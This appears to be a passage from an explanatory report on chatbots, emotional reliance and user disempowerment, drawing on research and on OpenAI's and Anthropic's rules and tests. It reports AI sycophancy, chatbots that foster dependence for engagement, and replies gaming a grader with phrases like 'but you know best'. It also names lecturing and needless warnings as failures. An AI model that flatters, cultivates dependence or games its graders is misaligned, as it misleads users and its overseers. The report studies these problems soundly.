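Suppose Ruth types, "Write an apology to my sister for staying away from Dad's funeral." A chatbot without memory of earlier conversations has no record of how often she has made such requests, and her message doesn't show whether she has already tried to write this apology herself. OpenAI acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation", including what the person will do with the reply.

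The chatbot must then guess what the user wants. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues had models choose which of three goals the user had before replying to a personal question: getting a fast answer, gaining lasting understanding, or working the matter out alone. Three commercial models chose the fast answer 47 to 58% of the time, while four small models that anyone can download chose it at most 8% of the time. The questions came from the same set, so the guess depended heavily on the model.

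Even a good guess about what Ruth wants tonight wouldn't show what she would approve of later. Cheng and colleagues have some evidence from 52 people who donated their chat histories. After seeing a report on how often they had asked for verdicts, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 about the right amount and 4 less than they would like. One reported feeling "a little gross". A chatbot that assumed they all approved of their use, or all disapproved, would have been wrong about nearly half of them. The report may have prompted some of the disapproval by drawing attention to the requests for verdicts.

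Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the kind of help they asked for most often, so a chatbot can't fully solve the problem by asking people how they use it, though it can ask what they want. Among the donors, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgement, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

A wrong guess can be too indulgent or too paternalistic. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to write an apology, and 20 of them would later wish they had written it themselves. Drafting for everyone fails those 20, but telling everyone to try first delays the other 80, some of whom may be unable to start without help. The chatbot could instead write the draft and offer to work from the person's own notes next time. Most people wouldn't mind this offer once, but they might if it came with every draft.

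Ruth could remove much of the guesswork by telling the chatbot to always ask for her own draft before it helps with a message to her family. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should take into account that she has said she wants to do more herself. But she can cancel the instruction at midnight. Under OpenAI's rules, the later of two conflicting instructions from the same user normally takes precedence. That is sensible when someone changes their mind about a holiday booking, but here it means that a request Ruth makes when tired overrides the decision she made after reviewing a month of messages.

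### Leaving the choice to adults

Both companies worry about interfering too much. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". They list lecturing, needless warnings and condescension among the ways Claude can fail, and they don't assume an unhelpful answer is safe.

There is a good case for this view. Ruth knows her sister, her own history and how much energy she has left tonight, while the chatbot has only what she has typed. If she would rather spend the evening with her children than on a letter, that is her decision. A friend who disapproves is one of several people she hears from, but a company that trains its chatbot to disapprove gives the same opinion to everyone who uses it. OpenAI makes the related argument that if it trained models to follow only the instructions it thought were good for society,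 it would be deciding moral questions for a vast number of people.

Sharma and colleagues are more worried about reliance, but they too argue that an AI system risks disempowering people when it replaces their values with its own, even with good intentions. A chatbot would be doing this if it refused, for the sake of Ruth's character, to write her apology.

But a chatbot influences people even when its maker leaves the choice to them. It produces a full draft within seconds and often suggests what to do next because its maker designed it to. Ruth also makes her choice in the moment, when she may want something she wouldn't approve of a week later. The argument for leaving adults alone is therefore strong against refusals and lectures, but much weaker against asking Ruth what she wants or keeping to a rule she has set for herself.

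The case is also weaker for children. OpenAI has separate principles for users under 18. These put teenagers' and children's safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and call for encouraging offline relationships.

### What people's ratings reward

Besides writing rules for a chatbot, companies commonly collect people's judgements of its replies and train a second system, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will like. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the preference model scores highly. As Sharma and colleagues explain, companies now also train on other material, including documents like Anthropic's constitution, but human feedback remains central. Most of this feedback records what people prefer when they give it.

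Those preferences can favour replies that the rules discourage. Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated interactions for their potential to disempower users. Interactions with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk was to someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

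Ratings fell when people noticed that something had gone wrong. Conversations in which someone appeared to have acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret, got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But those in which someone had taken on a false belief got more than average, presumably because the person still believed it. A company can therefore use ratings to detect a message that Ruth wishes she hadn't sent, but not a verdict on her sister that she wrongly accepts.

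The comparison is limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply to the same message. Someone may also give a thumbs up to a well-written letter without having an opinion on whether they should have asked a chatbot to write it.

The researchers then tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would discourage disempowering ones. They had Claude Opus 4.5 invent conversations in which a user invites a verdict or a script, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the best reply from increasingly large subsets of the 32.

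Anthropic's preference model left the share of disempowering replies close to where it started, however many replies it could choose from. By comparison, if half of the replies were disempowering, a model that always avoided them would pick one from a set of four only when all four were disempowering, or about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). So Anthropic's model didn't favour disempowering replies as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but training a chatbot to score well on it probably wouldn't make them much rarer either.

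These were artificial conversations, and the AI grader was inconsistent. Sharma and colleagues found that it sometimes judged identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A company that trained a chatbot against such a grader might teach the chatbot to add the phrase without changing its advice.

Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem when they retrained the four small models to give fewer verdicts. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, but an automated scoring system rated their replies lower in quality. The researchers then had 198 people compare replies from before and after the retraining. People chose the retrained model's reply 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked which would help them "develop their own interpretation".

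Changing the wording made a clear difference, but 53% is close enough to half that it could be chance. So people didn't clearly favour the newer replies, even when asked to think about their own judgement. They were reading answers to other people's questions, though, and had nothing to gain from working out the answers themselves. Small models may also be bad at helping someone think, and more people might have preferred replies from a better one.

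### Tests the companies have run

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on emotional reliance. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65 to 80% fewer replies that didn't fully follow OpenAI's own guidelines for conversations in several areas of mental health. OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to a user who says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace it.

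The figure for emotional reliance was the highest of these, but it depended on the test:

| Test of replies on emotional reliance | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| Over 1,000 difficult conversations, graded by software | The previous GPT-5 | Acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% |
| Difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

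In the second test, failures fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% drop and more than twice the improvement the clinicians found. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the clinicians compared the new model with an older one. But across OpenAI's mental health tests, pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time, so software has no firm standard to apply.

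OpenAI also aimed the update at a small group. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite. Ruth's letters and requests for verdicts wouldn't put her in this group, and her nightly talks would only if they seemed to be crowding out other people or harming her.

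Anthropic has worked to reduce Claude's flattery. It found Claude sycophantic in a quarter of relationship conversations, and reported in the same research that Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people in relationship guidance about half as often as Opus 4.6. If that reduction carried over fully to ordinary use, roughly one relationship conversation in eight would still be sycophantic.

Both companies measured the chatbot's replies but not what happened to the people who read them. If Ruth says she has stopped ringing her cousin and the chatbot suggests a call, the reply passes whether or not she calls. Some of the most reliant Claude users that Sharma and colleagues describe avoided other sources of support even though Claude had recommended them.

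The companies also wrote the standards, chose the conversations and decided what to publish. They have good reason to run such tests because outsiders can't see most of the conversations, but they also have an interest in the results. OpenAI could learn more by testing a change on a random half of its users and asking both halves, months later, whom they had been talking to. Its month-long trial with the MIT Media Lab shows it can run such studies.

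Evidence on later models is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios covering as much of its *Model Spec* as possible, and reported that its models had broadly become better at following the rules. But Cheng and colleagues, who work outside the companies, found that recent commercial models gave verdicts on who was in the wrong more often than smaller downloadable ones. The models differed in size as well as age, so this doesn't show that commercial chatbots are getting worse. A company could also make its chatbot better at directing lonely people back to their friends without stopping it from giving other users these verdicts.

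### The business of being needed

Shi and colleagues argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that companies have strong incentives to get people to spend more time with chatbots, send more messages and return more often. They think these incentives push companies towards chatbots that agree with users, flatter them and remember them.

The strength of the incentive depends on how a company earns money. When a customer pays a flat monthly fee, every message adds to the company's costs, so an extra hour of conversation benefits the company little beyond making the customer less likely to cancel. That hour would be worth more if the company sold advertising. Under either model, a customer who feels unable to cope without the chatbot is valuable to the company.

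Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised not to exploit users' reliance. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. They also acknowledge that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success. OpenAI bars its models from pursuing revenue as a goal. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, ChatGPT should point out that the free plan may be enough.

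OpenAI also commits to training its models for users' benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site", but the commitment doesn't define which time is beneficial. Ruth's 17 nights of conversation in September could count either way, and her thumbs-up wouldn't show which. The commitment also covers only what the model writes. OpenAI points out that the *Model Spec* describes the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory.

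### California's law and a proposed notice

Laws could make some of these promises binding. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, applies to companies that offer companion chatbots to people in the state. According to Shi and colleagues, it requires these companies to have safeguards for vulnerable users and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might be misled.

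It is less clear whether the law covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Shi and colleagues call its definition of a companion chatbot reasonably broad, but they want it to clearly include general-purpose systems. They argue that whether the law applies should depend on what a chatbot does in practice, not on what its maker designed it for. That would fit how people use these systems, since most of the "companion users" in the Elon University survey used ChatGPT.

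Including general-purpose chatbots might not change much for Ruth. She already knows that she is talking to an AI, and she isn't in immediate danger. Shi and colleagues recognise this limit. They object that the law deals with single conversations, whereas the change that worries them builds up over months, and they propose several further requirements:

- a warning at sign-up that conversations may turn into emotional support and make people less inclined to seek it from others
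- a short notice when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support
- regular prompts to share the same worry with a friend, relative or professional
- a limit on how much the chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next
- independent audits of whether heavy use goes with loneliness or less human contact

The notice responds most directly to Ruth's situation. It would appear when she stopped asking about wording and began talking about her shame, a change that is otherwise easy to miss. She could carry on, but she would at least know that she was now asking for a different kind of help.

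A system that detects emotional conversations would send many of these notices by mistake, because such conversations are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 conversations turn emotional, in line with the 3% that Shi and colleagues cite. If the system caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would send 27 correct notices and about 48 mistaken ones. Ruth might get several while asking about the gas bill and learn to ignore them. A correct notice could also hurt someone who has just admitted to feeling ashamed. They may take it as a sign that they have said too much, and if they have nobody else to confide in, they may keep the problem to themselves.

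Nobody seems to have tested such a notice, and similar warnings have a poor record. Telling people that a writing assistant was biased didn't stop it from shifting their opinions, and telling them that AI exaggerates didn't make them edit more. But those people had to resist an influence they couldn't feel, whereas Ruth could recognise what this notice describes as soon as she read it.

Slightly more evidence supports prompting users to contact other people. The students whose loneliness fell faster with the Flourish app had received such prompts, along with many other things. The case for limiting a chatbot's memory is weaker, since people in the relationship-advice experiment felt no closer to a chatbot that remembered them, at least over five days.

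Audits would give people outside the companies evidence that they can't now collect. But an audit that only compared heavy users with light ones couldn't show whether the chatbot had caused any difference. A regulator could instead require companies to introduce notices or memory limits for a random group of users first, and to publish any change in how often those people talked to friends and family.
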